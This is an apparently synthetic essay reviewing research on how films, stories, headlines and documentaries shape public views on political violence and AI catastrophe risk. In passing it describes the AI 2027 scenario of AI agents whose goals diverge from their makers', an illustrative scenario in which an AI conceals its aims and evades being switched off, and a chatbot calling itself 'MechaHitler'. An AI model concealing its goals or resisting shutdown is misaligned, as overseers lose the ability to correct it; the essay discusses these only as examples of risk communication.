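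Participants were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When Jones and Paris asked 973 of them what the study was about, only two correctly guessed a hypothesis. But participants watched the clips and answered the questions in the same session, so the experiments do not show whether anyone still held these views a week later. Jones and Paris also ran all three experiments, so a replication by another team would be more useful than a fourth experiment by them.

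### Film violence, news and fiction

Seeing violence of any kind might cause the effect, so another group in the second experiment watched almost six minutes of fights and car crashes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no oppressive government. In an article for Good Authority, a website where political scientists explain their research, Jones and Paris report that these clips did not significantly increase approval of political violence.

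In the third experiment, the comparison group read and watched news about the 2013 and 2014 protests in Thailand, when crowds stormed government buildings and police fired rubber bullets. Jones and Paris conclude that fiction can affect attitudes more than real events do. However, part of the difference between the film and news groups arose because the news slightly lowered approval of violence. Participants' average rating of how effective violent action is was 41 after *The Hunger Games*, 33 after the news and 38 in the group shown nothing, so the news group's lower rating accounted for more than half of the difference.

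Besides being real or fictional, the two sets of clips differed in how clearly they showed the government to be in the wrong. The news included interviews with government supporters, an election that the opposition boycotted and possible abuses by both sides. In *The Hunger Games*, government planes bomb a hospital. A documentary about a regime that murders children might have affected viewers as much as the film did, and a novel about a messy revolt against an elected government might have had no effect.

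Emotion may explain part of the difference. People who watched *The Hunger Games* felt more upset than those who watched the Thai news, but also more inspired (an average of 0.45 compared with 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1).

### Is this the wrong direction?

Whether the participants drew a bad conclusion depends on what kind of government they had in mind. Many people who oppose political violence in a democracy would accept armed rebellion against a government like the one in the film. The question did not specify how unjust the government was, so some participants may have pictured a harsher one after watching the clips without changing their principles. It would be more worrying if they applied the new answer to an elected government they merely disliked, but Jones and Paris did not ask about this.

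Collins's original trilogy is less favourable to rebellion than the clips. In its last book, *Mockingjay*, the rebel leader proposes a new Hunger Games for the children of the defeated side. Someone who reads all three books might therefore reach a different conclusion from someone who watches 18 minutes of clips.

Viewers did not adopt every view the films might seem to encourage. Although the hero is a young woman who fights, the clips did not make viewers more likely to think women are suited to leadership or combat. In the third experiment, viewers' support for equal opportunities for women in combat was nine points out of 100 lower than the control group's. Trust in politicians did not fall, despite a common fear that dark fiction erodes it, and support for open political debate rose slightly.

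In a later essay, *Why reading dystopian fiction can rouse real-world radicals*, Jones and Paris suggest that such stories may usefully keep citizens alert to injustice, including injustice involving AI. In a related study, the Italian psychologist Loris Vezzali and his colleagues randomly assigned 89 high-school students either to read the Hunger Games books at school and discuss key passages or to do neither, according to PsyPost's *Reading The Hunger Games can reduce prejudice and promote collective action* (2020). The discussions may have mattered as much as the books, since the control group had none.

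Approving of violence on a slider is also very different from committing it. Jones and Paris think dystopian fiction alone is very unlikely to cause political violence, because that also depends on grievances, resources and opportunity. J.M. Berger, who writes about extremism, notes that only a handful of the enormous number of radical dystopian works can be said to have influenced political outcomes.

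### Reminding people of killer robots

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using films to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation by surveying a representative sample of 1,000 Americans, as they describe in an article for Good Authority.

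Young and Carpenter asked people which films and series they had seen from a list of popular science fiction, including several about killer robots. Half of the sample got this list before the questions about autonomous weapons, as a reminder, and half got it afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made a difference. Neither the reminder nor the label significantly affected opposition to the weapons in the sample as a whole.

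People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons than others, and the reminder strengthened opposition only among the most devoted viewers. Because people chose how many films to watch, the difference between heavy viewers and others may reflect the kind of people who watch a lot of science fiction, not the effect of the films. The effect of the reminder is better evidence because the reminder's timing was random, but it appeared in only a small part of the sample and needs replication.

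The lack of an overall effect is limited evidence about the influence of films. A list of titles is a weak reminder, and comparing two groups of 500 could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.18 or more. More importantly, both groups had grown up with the same films. If *The Terminator* had made nearly everyone more wary of armed robots decades ago, the two groups would still have shown no difference.

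The reasons people gave are some evidence against this possibility, although people do not always know where their fears come from. Only a few mentioned science fiction, while others raised moral or tactical objections to letting machines decide whom to kill. In an earlier survey, Carpenter likewise found that the label "killer robots" made no difference to opposition. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military, who have better sources of information about weapons than films.

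Opposition to autonomous weapons may also be less firm than surveys suggest. According to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, experiments in the United States indicate that support depends on the circumstances of their use, so people who oppose these weapons in general may still support a particular use.

### Surveys of science fiction viewers

Most other evidence on films about AI comes from surveys that measure viewing and opinions at the same time. Nader, Toprac and colleagues used focus groups and a national survey with 1,222 responses for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). They found that Americans' knowledge of AI was patchy, and that their beliefs about AI in entertainment were related to their beliefs about real AI. Films may have shaped those beliefs, but people who already expect machines to turn on us will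 probably also find *The Terminator* more realistic.

In other surveys, people who watch more science fiction are often more favourable to new technology, even though many of the films are warnings. In February 2024, researchers asked 1,015 American adults about two technologies that do not yet exist: copying a human mind into a computer, and transforming other planets so that people could live on them. Frequent viewers of science fiction were more supportive of both. Yet episodes of *Black Mirror*, a series about the dangers of technology, show copied minds trapped as servants or tortured with electric shocks. Films meant as warnings may still make a technology exciting, even when they show it going wrong.

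The same survey asked how immersed people felt when watching science fiction. More immersed viewers were more likely to expect both technologies and to support transforming planets, but no more likely to support copying minds. Anyone who rarely watched science fiction automatically received an immersion score of zero, so the score partly reflects how much people watched, and the result is weaker evidence for the theory of transportation than it appears. Following science news predicted all four answers, so a general interest in science may explain much of the pattern.

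An invented example shows how existing attitudes could produce such results. Suppose that 300 people in a sample of 1,000 are enthusiastic about technology, and that 60% of them often watch science fiction, compared with 20% of the other 700. The frequent viewers will include 180 enthusiasts and 140 others, so 56% of them will be enthusiasts, compared with 18% of everyone else. A survey would find that frequent viewers are about three times as likely to be enthusiasts, even though no film has changed anyone's mind.

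Age can create a similar pattern. In Jones and Paris's experiments, people who already knew *The Hunger Games* rated violence as eight points more justified than other people did. Adjusting for age and sex reduced the gap to six points, partly because younger people were more accepting of violence. Researchers can adjust for age, but they rarely measure everything else that leads a person to choose a film about rebellion.

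In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) surveyed the same national sample of Americans more than once to see whose views changed. People who followed technology news became more supportive of AI. Watching science fiction was related to change only when combined with other habits, such as following the news or talking about technology. This is better evidence than a single survey, but the people who became more supportive may still have differed from the rest in unmeasured ways.

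Brewer and colleagues also describe an experiment that paired pictures with text about AI. Support was highest when people saw friendly helper robots and read about AI as social progress. It was lowest when they saw menacing machines such as Skynet, the system that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and read about AI as an uncontrollable danger. A film's effect may therefore depend on what viewers hear about AI elsewhere.

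Viewers' conclusions also depend on which films they watch. A fan of *Star Trek* spends hours watching Data, a kind and heroic android, but counts as the same sort of viewer as a fan of *The Terminator*. Bode et al. (2024) point out in *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* that researchers know more about which stories people tell about intelligent machines than about how the public receives those stories.

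### Imagining a future and expecting it

Surveys usually measure what people support or think likely. A film might change neither and still affect which futures come easily to mind, because people can picture a future without thinking it likely or even possible.

For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of whom was studying science or engineering. They interviewed half in 2021–22 and the other half in 2024–25, after ChatGPT had appeared. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, regardless of how likely either was, and separately asked what the student expected.

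Students easily imagined bad futures, including machine dictatorships, wars between humans and robots, and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Good futures were vaguer and closer to the present. Students hoped for better healthcare, or for machines that would wash the dishes, but few described a society organised differently. Vicsek and Pinter call this imbalance an "imagination gap".

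Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction without being asked, although only 15 said they liked the genre. Seven of the eight who said science fiction had not influenced them still mentioned it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." People can evidently pick up a film's plot from jokes and conversations. Experiments that compare viewers with non-viewers would miss this influence, because it reaches both groups.

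The students could imagine these scenarios well but generally did not expect them to happen. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it entirely unrealistic. Most thought it exaggerated real problems, and they tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. A few disliked the films' negativity so much that they became more positive about AI.

The interviews show that the gap exists among these students, but not that films caused it, because the study had no comparison group who had grown up without such films. One student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy offers less drama, so bad futures might be easier to describe in any culture. The plots are also much older than cinema. In *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása*, a review of research on science fiction about AI and robots, Pintér (2026) traces them to myths such as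 those of Prometheus and Pandora's box. Films may have added details to a fear that people already had.

Vicsek and Pinter argue that people need an attractive picture of the future to work towards it. If they are right, a lack of such pictures also matters for concern about future generations, because someone who can picture only ruined futures may think little would be lost if there were no future generations.

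### Do films distract people from likelier harms?

Critics say that films about robot uprisings distract the public from problems AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and lost jobs. The interviews partly support this claim. Students spoke at length about distant catastrophes and said less about present problems, especially in the first round. But the researchers had asked them to imagine a very bad future, which made them less likely to mention problems such as biased loan decisions.

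The second round is harder for the critics to explain. By 2024 many students had used ChatGPT or similar tools, and they talked more about misinformation, jobs and fairness. They still knew the films, so familiarity with *The Terminator* had not stopped them from noticing more immediate problems. Different students took part in each round, and AI was in the news far more by the second, so we can't tell how much of the change came from using the tools.

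None of this shows that worry about one danger reduces worry about another. To test that, researchers would have to show some people a film about an AI takeover and see whether they worried less about bias or job losses than people who hadn't watched it. Experiments with explicit warnings about AI come closer to this test, but they don't measure the effect of films.

The criticism also assumes that losing control of AI is the more distant danger, which AI researchers dispute. If it could happen within a few decades, the most harmful effect of the films may be to convince viewers that it won't happen until the twenty-second century. Viewers would then picture the danger vividly but see no need for anyone to act on it now.

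### Do films make real warnings seem fanciful?

People may find it easier to dismiss a warning that sounds like a film plot. Vicsek and Pinter think this could happen with warnings about AI, but they infer it from some students' reactions to exaggerated films and did not test it. The closest evidence is about climate change. British viewers considered extreme events less likely after seeing *The Day After Tomorrow*. People who disbelieve a film may still absorb false claims from it, as readers in Appel and Richter's experiment did from a story they knew was invented.

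Experts can also use films to dismiss the public's concerns. Pintér describes research by the media scholar Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied media coverage. Kitzinger argues that science fiction lets scientists blame films for people's fears about a technology and so avoid discussing those fears, although nobody has established how much the films influence public opinion. Yet scientists may regard science fiction as a good source of inspiration for their own work.

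The dispute over autonomous weapons fits her argument. Opponents of a ban blamed popular culture for the public's unease, but most people in Young and Carpenter's survey gave reasons unrelated to films. A campaigner who illustrates a serious warning with a picture of the Terminator makes it easier to dismiss that unease as a product of popular culture, and the survey suggests that reminding people of the film would do little to persuade anyone except devoted fans.

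## Stories and scenarios about AI catastrophe

*The Terminator* was made to entertain people. More recently, researchers and campaigners have written and filmed warnings about AI that they want the public to take literally. They mainly fear existential risk, the danger that AI could cause human extinction or permanently take away humanity's control over its future.

Warnings about AI catastrophe come in several formats. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that we should expect a disaster in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some forecasters write their predictions as a story, with dates and a chain of events they consider plausible. The best-known example is *AI 2027*. Film-makers can dramatise a catastrophe with invented characters or make a documentary about real people who fear one. Researchers have tested headlines, articles and short videos on thousands of people,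 but no one seems to have measured how a full-length scenario, drama or documentary about AI catastrophe affects its audience.

### Headlines about extinction

For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three pre-registered experiments to test whether talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They found all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples by gender and political ideology.

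Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, each with a few opening lines, on one of three topics: AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. They started from real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

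| Effect of the existential headlines, in scale points | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

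Only the increases of 0.28, 0.25 and 0.18 remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran. The headlines therefore made people see AI as slightly more capable of catastrophe. The largest of these increases, 0.28, is 7% of the range of a five-point scale. The question asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm, so we can't tell whether people thought a catastrophe more probable or only more possible.

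Warnings about extinction do not seem to make people less worried about bias or misinformation, at least in the short run. The best evidence that they do is from the May experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less. The drop was 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051). The larger experiment in June found a slight increase instead and, judging by its P value, rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points.

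Participants worried more about immediate harms than existential ones throughout. In June, every group considered AI more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to cause them within ten years. Surprisingly, participants thought existential harms would have about the same impact as immediate ones if they happened. People who took extinction literally would presumably have rated its impact far above that of biased decisions.

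People can worry about two problems at once more easily than regulators can work on both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result does not show whether talk of extinction diverts funding, expertise or regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can hide harms researchers have already documented.

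Hoes and Gilardi call their headlines "narratives", meaning competing interpretations of what makes AI dangerous. The headlines had no characters or plot for readers to become absorbed in. A headline may report that scientists fear extinction, whereas a scenario describes how it might happen and who would be there. A story might therefore raise concern more than headlines do. It might also crowd out other worries more, because an absorbed reader thinks about little else. The participants answered right after reading, and Hoes and Gilardi report no later measurement.

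### Articles and videos

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for public awareness of such risks, ran two early tests of real news items. In the first, summarised in its *Paper Summary*, 500 American and Dutch participants each read an article or watched a video, including items from CNN and Vox. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% beforehand to 20.3% afterwards.

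The second test, in April 2023, covered seven items and 350 Americans. According to Existential Risk Observatory's *AI x-risk in the news*, average estimates rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, with the largest increase for an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*. Concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Items from outlets that participants trusted tended to have larger effects than items from Fox News, but only 50 people saw each item, so the ranking is unreliable.

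These increases look large next to Hoes and Gilardi's, but neither test had a control group. Participants answered the same questions just before and after an alarming news item, which made the researchers' aim obvious. The Observatory did not check how long the effects lasted.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a better-designed study, done as a master's project at Oxford. It randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles about AI risk, which were fearful, hopeful or mixed in tone. The fearful article produced the largest increases in perceived risk and in support for a six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9% gave the risk the highest possible rating, compared with 2% of the control group.

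All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though not significantly higher than after the others. Readers of the hopeful article found its message more credible than the fearful one and were more likely to think regulation would work. As in the climate experiments, people may need a reason to believe something can be done. But there was only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results.

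Storytellers often give AI a personality, which critics fear will mislead people. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared explanatory articles that described AI in human terms with versions that did not, and found little or no difference in readers' opinions. By contrast, 97 people who read excerpts from published warnings about AI changed their views substantially within a single session. A text's claims about the danger seem to matter more than whether it describes AI in human terms. Films may work differently, however, because a talking robot on a screen is much more humanlike than an AI described in an article.

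### A public event at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He talked for about 13 minutes, spent 35 minutes discussing counterarguments raised by Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after. The event presented an argument rather than a story, but it lasted about as long as a television drama and had a live audience.

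Attendees answered anonymously on their phones. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies kept developing it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

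| How much people had heard about the subject before | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Newcomers may have changed their minds more because they heard arguments that the others already knew. But Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, so people who had just changed their minds might have decided that they hadn't known much before. That would produce the same pattern. The drop among experts came from only two people.

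The audience was not representative of the public, since these people had chosen to spend a weekday evening hearing about a book with this title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and the audience's median estimate of the danger was about 50%. The median among AI researchers in a 2023 survey was 5%, though that question did not ask them to assume that companies would proceed unimpeded.

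Only 89 of about 180 attendees completed both surveys. If nobody else in the room changed their estimate, the average increase was about three percentage points instead of six. There was no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject, and some attendees may have felt they ought to report more worry after an hour with the speaker. Kestin and Soares discuss most of these limits. They did not survey anyone again later, so the results show only how people felt as they left. One advantage over a survey that spans several months is that news about AI is unlikely to have changed people's minds during the event.

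### Short stories about victims

A few researchers have tested texts that are closer to stories. For an honours thesis led by Tabi Ward, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one short text about an AI risk such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. For each risk, one version described an individual victim and another used statistics to show the scale of the problem. According to *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, every text increased concern, but the ones about individual victims increased it significantly more.

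Participants also rated the stories about victims as more vivid, and the researchers conclude that vividness explains the difference. But they did not vary vividness separately, so participants may have rated a story as more vivid because it worried them more.

Most of the stories were about harms that have already happened. The exception, an invented story about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, was the most compelling. This is encouraging for anyone writing about future catastrophes, but a single victim of a chemical attack is much easier to picture than the end of humanity. People who became more concerned about AI after reading the story may also have been thinking of terrorists rather than machines escaping human control.

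*The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write a story about their own lives as if some policy risk had come true. In an experiment on satellite cybersecurity with 894 people, writing such a story changed policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading an expert's short description of the same scenario. In another experiment, on science funding with 1,007 people, the difference was only 0.16. Compared with writing about something unrelated, the difference in that experiment was 0.10 and not statistically significant.

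The experiments used the same method with different results, so a technique that works for one distant risk may not work for another. People may have had firmer views about science funding, or found it harder to imagine how a cut in research budgets would affect them. Neither experiment was about AI catastrophe, and writing about one's own life takes more effort than watching a film.

### *AI 2027* and its video

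*AI 2027* is a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI agents take over more and more work and speed up AI research, but turn out not to share their makers' goals. People must then choose between slowing down and racing ahead. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) describes it as a combination of forecasting and storytelling, and notes that US Vice President JD Vance says he has read it, though we don't know whether it changed anything he did.

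80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, turned the scenario into a YouTube video. Chana Messinger reports in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025) that the team had hoped for 15,000 to 50,000 views and got 8.9 million by December 2025. The video cost about $160,000, including staff time, or 11 cents per hour watched. By March 2026 it had passed 10 million views.

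The average view covered 29% of the video, or a little under ten minutes. The catastrophe comes late in the story. Unless people skipped ahead, at most about a third of views reached the last tenth of the video. Film audiences usually stay until the end, so ten million views of the video are not equivalent to ten million people watching a television drama.

Messinger says the team lacks good data on who is watching or whether the video changes what they do. When a reader asked about the team's goals, she replied that it had no measure of success yet, so it did not know how much impact it was having. She suggested that an hour of watching might be worth anywhere from a third to a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the organisation's website. The team also wants viewers to act on what they have learned, but isn't sure what to ask of them.

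About 97% of the viewers who rated the video liked it, but they may already have agreed with it. No one seems to have questioned people before and after they watched the video or read the original scenario.

People also disagree about whether a story is the right format for a forecast. 80,000 Hours chose a story because it thought that viewers who did not yet know or trust the organisation would watch one, whereas a video arguing that AI might be an existential risk would depend more on trust. One reader's intuition was that a story requires more trust, because a sceptic can examine an argument's stated assumptions one at a time, but a viewer of a story has to trust whoever chose the events. In the comments on the retrospective, another reader complained that the video did not make clear how much the scenario depends on guesses.

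This objection seems right about what viewers ought to believe, but they may not respond that way. According to Green and Brock, readers absorbed in a story argue back less, so it may persuade people who have no particular reason to trust the storyteller. The team has since moved towards argument anyway. Messinger and Floyd (2026) explain in *New Video* that their first two videos had been "circling around the central message", so they made a third about the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

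### *The AI Doc*

The documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* follows its co-director, Daniel Roher, as he prepares to become a father and asks AI experts what kind of world his child will live in. A parent's worry about their child is an obvious way to connect viewers with people in the future, though this child will be born within months.

The people promoting *The AI Doc* have *The Day After* in mind. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, who appear in the film, began a podcast episode with the 1983 broadcast of *The Day After* and Reagan's reaction to it. The studies of that broadcast found no change in the public's views on nuclear policy.

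The Numbers' *The AI Doc* (2026) reports that the film opened in 786 American cinemas in March 2026 and took about $1.27 million in total. At around $12 a ticket, that is roughly 100,000 people, or a thousandth of the audience for *The Day After*. In September the film arrived on Netflix and other streaming services. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) calls for "massive public pressure" and says that "hundreds of millions of people" can now see the film. That figure counts everyone who could watch it, whether or not they have.

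There appears to be no study of what viewers concluded. They might reasonably differ, because Roher interviews both people who expect disaster and people who expect enormous benefits. The linguist Emily Bender, whom he also interviewed, thinks the film misinforms its audience. In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Muldowney and Bender (2026) call it "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". In their view, the optimists and the pessimists both exaggerate what AI can do, so a viewer could leave more worried and less well informed.

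### Should someone fund a film?

*Someone should fund an AGI Blockbuster*, a 2025 forum post, argues for a big-budget drama about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. According to the post, the public associates AI catastrophe with *The Terminator* and dismisses it, and essays on the technical problem will never reach most people. The post also argues that policymakers will not act until public opinion changes, and that a frightening, realistic film may be the only way to change it.

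The proposed film would begin in mid-2025 with clumsy chatbots and biased algorithms while the world's attention is elsewhere. Progress would speed up gradually until the world ends in the last few minutes, so that viewers experience exponential growth instead of hearing about it. The author wants no evil robots, and one commenter agrees, suggesting that an AI that misinterprets its instructions might be more frightening than a malicious one. The commenter also hopes that viewers will remember the film when events in it start to happen in reality.

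The case relies on earlier films, and the evidence about those is weaker than the post suggests. The post credits *The Day After* with contributing to Reagan's policy reversal, but Reagan already feared nuclear war. It credits the climate film *The Day After Tomorrow* with changing viewers' priorities, although people chose for themselves whether to see it. It also credits *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film about tiny armed drones, with prompting policy debates and regulation, but governments had been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014. The author does acknowledge that the effect of *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's climate documentary, may fade without reinforcement.

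The most practical objection to funding a film is its cost. One commenter had heard that total spending on making AI safe was around $150 million and doubted anyone in the field could afford a blockbuster. A two-hour film that cost $50 million and earned nothing back would need about 230 million viewers to match the *AI 2027* video's cost of 11 cents per hour of viewing. A successful film would earn money, but that gives studios their own reason to make it. Commenters pointed out that at least two films about misaligned AI were already in production, which weakens the case for spending charitable money on a third.

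Others doubt that the message would work even if the film did well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) agrees that campaigners need to mobilise the public, but argues that talking directly about existential risk won't build the movement they want. Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about present harms fits this view but doesn't prove it. The headlines in their study did raise concern about catastrophe, and people who worry about lost jobs may not support measures to prevent a loss of control.

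The proposed ending is probably a mistake, because it could leave viewers frightened but no clearer about how to prevent a disaster, as *The Day After* did. The film described in the post would cover policies such as limits on computing power and compulsory testing before release, but ending the world anyway would suggest that they don't work. One commenter suggested a plot that seems better, in which the main character keeps reliving the same years, trying research, protest and politics in turn, until countries begin negotiating an agreement that might succeed. The audience would see several responses and why most of them fail.

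A film-maker could test whether this works for a small fraction of the cost of a blockbuster by shooting a 20-minute film with two endings, showing each version to a randomly chosen group, and questioning everyone again after a month.

### How worried people already are

A film cannot create concern that people already have. In a YouGov poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, cited by Kestin and Soares, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Agreeing with a statement is easy, however, and people could do so without ranking AI against jobs or prices.

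Far fewer people think of AI unprompted. The Existential Risk Observatory asks Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century, and counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the results up to the second half of 2026:

| Survey | Mentioned AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
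| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Latest, 2026 | 34% |

If the last two surveys each had 300 participants, the true increase between them was probably between 3 and 17 percentage points. Participants came from Prolific, whose users are more educated and more liberal than Americans in general, so the trend is more informative than the level. The post likewise does not treat the 34% as very meaningful by itself.

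People can also mention AI in this list without making it a priority. Someone might name it third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, while considering all three almost impossible. Bias, misinformation and job losses came first when Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI's harms in general. Their data are from 2024, and nobody has repeated an experiment of this kind since the incidents of 2026. Campaigners for *The AI Doc* seem to have noticed what people care about, since they promote it as a film about jobs, surveillance, relationships and children.

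The public and AI experts disagree about much, but neither group trusts the government or companies to regulate AI, according to survey results that Rob Wiblin discusses in a podcast interview with the pollster Eileen Yam, recorded in September 2025. People who feel this distrust may not need a film to make them worry, and may be more interested in which rules would work and who could be trusted to enforce them.

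### Separating a story from the news

The increase in awareness happened in the same months as the release of *The AI Doc*, but the film can't have caused much of it directly. Its cinema audience was about 0.04% of American adults, so a survey of 300 people would include about 0.1 viewers on average. The *AI 2027* video had a much larger audience, but even if each of its ten million views came from a different American adult, it would have reached only about 4% of American adults. If the video led a third of those viewers to start naming AI as a possible cause of extinction, national awareness would rise by little more than one percentage point.

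Real events are a more likely cause. The Observatory's author suspects faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer" of 2026, when incidents involving AI received a lot of media attention. *The AI Doc* (2026), Democracy Now!'s October interview with Roher and Harris, also notes that hacks and other incidents since the film's release have increased alarm among people who study the subject. Anyone who surveyed viewers in March and again in October would have measured the combined effect of the film and the summer's events.

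Incidents and stories also affect each other. People who have seen a film about rogue AI may pay more attention when the news reports an incident, and people who have read about an incident may be more likely to watch the film. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers would count the incident's effect as part of the film's. Storytellers also use real incidents as material. The second video from 80,000 Hours was about Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler" in 2025. It had fewer views than the *AI 2027* video, but people watched a larger share of it on average.

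Random assignment would solve most of this problem. Researchers could recruit people who have not seen *The AI Doc*, pay a randomly chosen half to watch it and the rest to watch a documentary on another subject, and question everyone after one month and after six. Both groups would see the same news in the meantime, so a later difference between them would come from the film. With about 1,600 people in each group at the end, the researchers could reliably detect an effect of d = 0.1.

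The result would still depend on what happened during those six months. A serious AI incident might worry nearly everyone, whether or not they had seen the film, leaving no difference to detect. Or the film might affect viewers only after such an incident, when they recognised what they had seen on screen. An experiment that ended before the next incident would miss this delayed effect.

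## When it is responsible to use stories to raise concern

Even if an experiment showed that a documentary about AI left viewers more worried six months later, it would not show whether they ought to be more worried, or whether changing their minds this way was fair to them. The answers depend partly on ethics and partly on evidence about how stories mislead people.

### The case for telling stories

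*Memory and Probability*, a paper on how memory affects estimates of risk, offers an explanation of why people overestimate the probability of unlikely events when prompted to think of them, and neglect them otherwise. Someone who has never pictured an engineered pandemic may in effect be treating its probability as zero. A novel about one would at least make them see it as possible.

Plain warnings may not be enough. *Feeling Emotions for Future People* (Andina and Sacco, 2023) cites several philosophers who think our emotions are badly suited to slow and distant dangers. It quotes one of them, Dale Jamieson, who writes that we hear about climate change from scientists, "but we do not sense it and so we do not act".

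A story may also correct a bias that people would recognise in themselves. Coleman and DeSteno's participants thought that a broken ankle would hurt about as much in 2047 as today, yet felt less distress about the future injury. A vivid story could bring their feelings into line with what they already believe. But the same research found people lukewarm about counting future lives equally with present ones. A story that persuades them to do so changes their values, so this defence doesn't apply to it.

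Avoiding stories wouldn't be neutral. Advertisers, journalists and politicians constantly tell stories about people alive today, while future people can't tell their own. If people who worry about the far future use only statistics, the public will hear stories only about the present. This seems to be the best argument for telling stories about future people, though it doesn't justify inaccurate ones.

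### A detailed path is less likely than it feels

Each event added to a plot makes the whole sequence less likely. For example, a story might have an AI company automate its research, a rival catch up, the company skip a safety test, the AI conceal its aims, and everyone fail to switch it off. If each of these five steps has a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has about a 17% chance.

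| Steps in the scenario | Chance that all of them happen |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 3 | 34% |
| 4 | 24% |
| 5 | 17% |

The last figure is 0.7 to the fifth power. For the whole scenario to be even 50% likely, each step would need a probability of about 87%. But a reader who finds every step believable may think the ending is likely too.

The conjunction fallacy is judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. In experiments in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked different groups to estimate the probability of an outcome in the following year, either alone or together with a possible cause. The first row of the table comes from Canadian students, and the other rows come from participants in a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts.

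| Outcome | Alone | With a cause | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | 3.1% | A Californian earthquake |
| The United States and Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | 0.47% | A Russian invasion of Poland |
| American oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | 0.36% | A dramatic rise in oil prices |

The outcome and its cause together can't be more likely than the outcome alone, since relations might also break down for another reason. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people think about how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability influences their answer.

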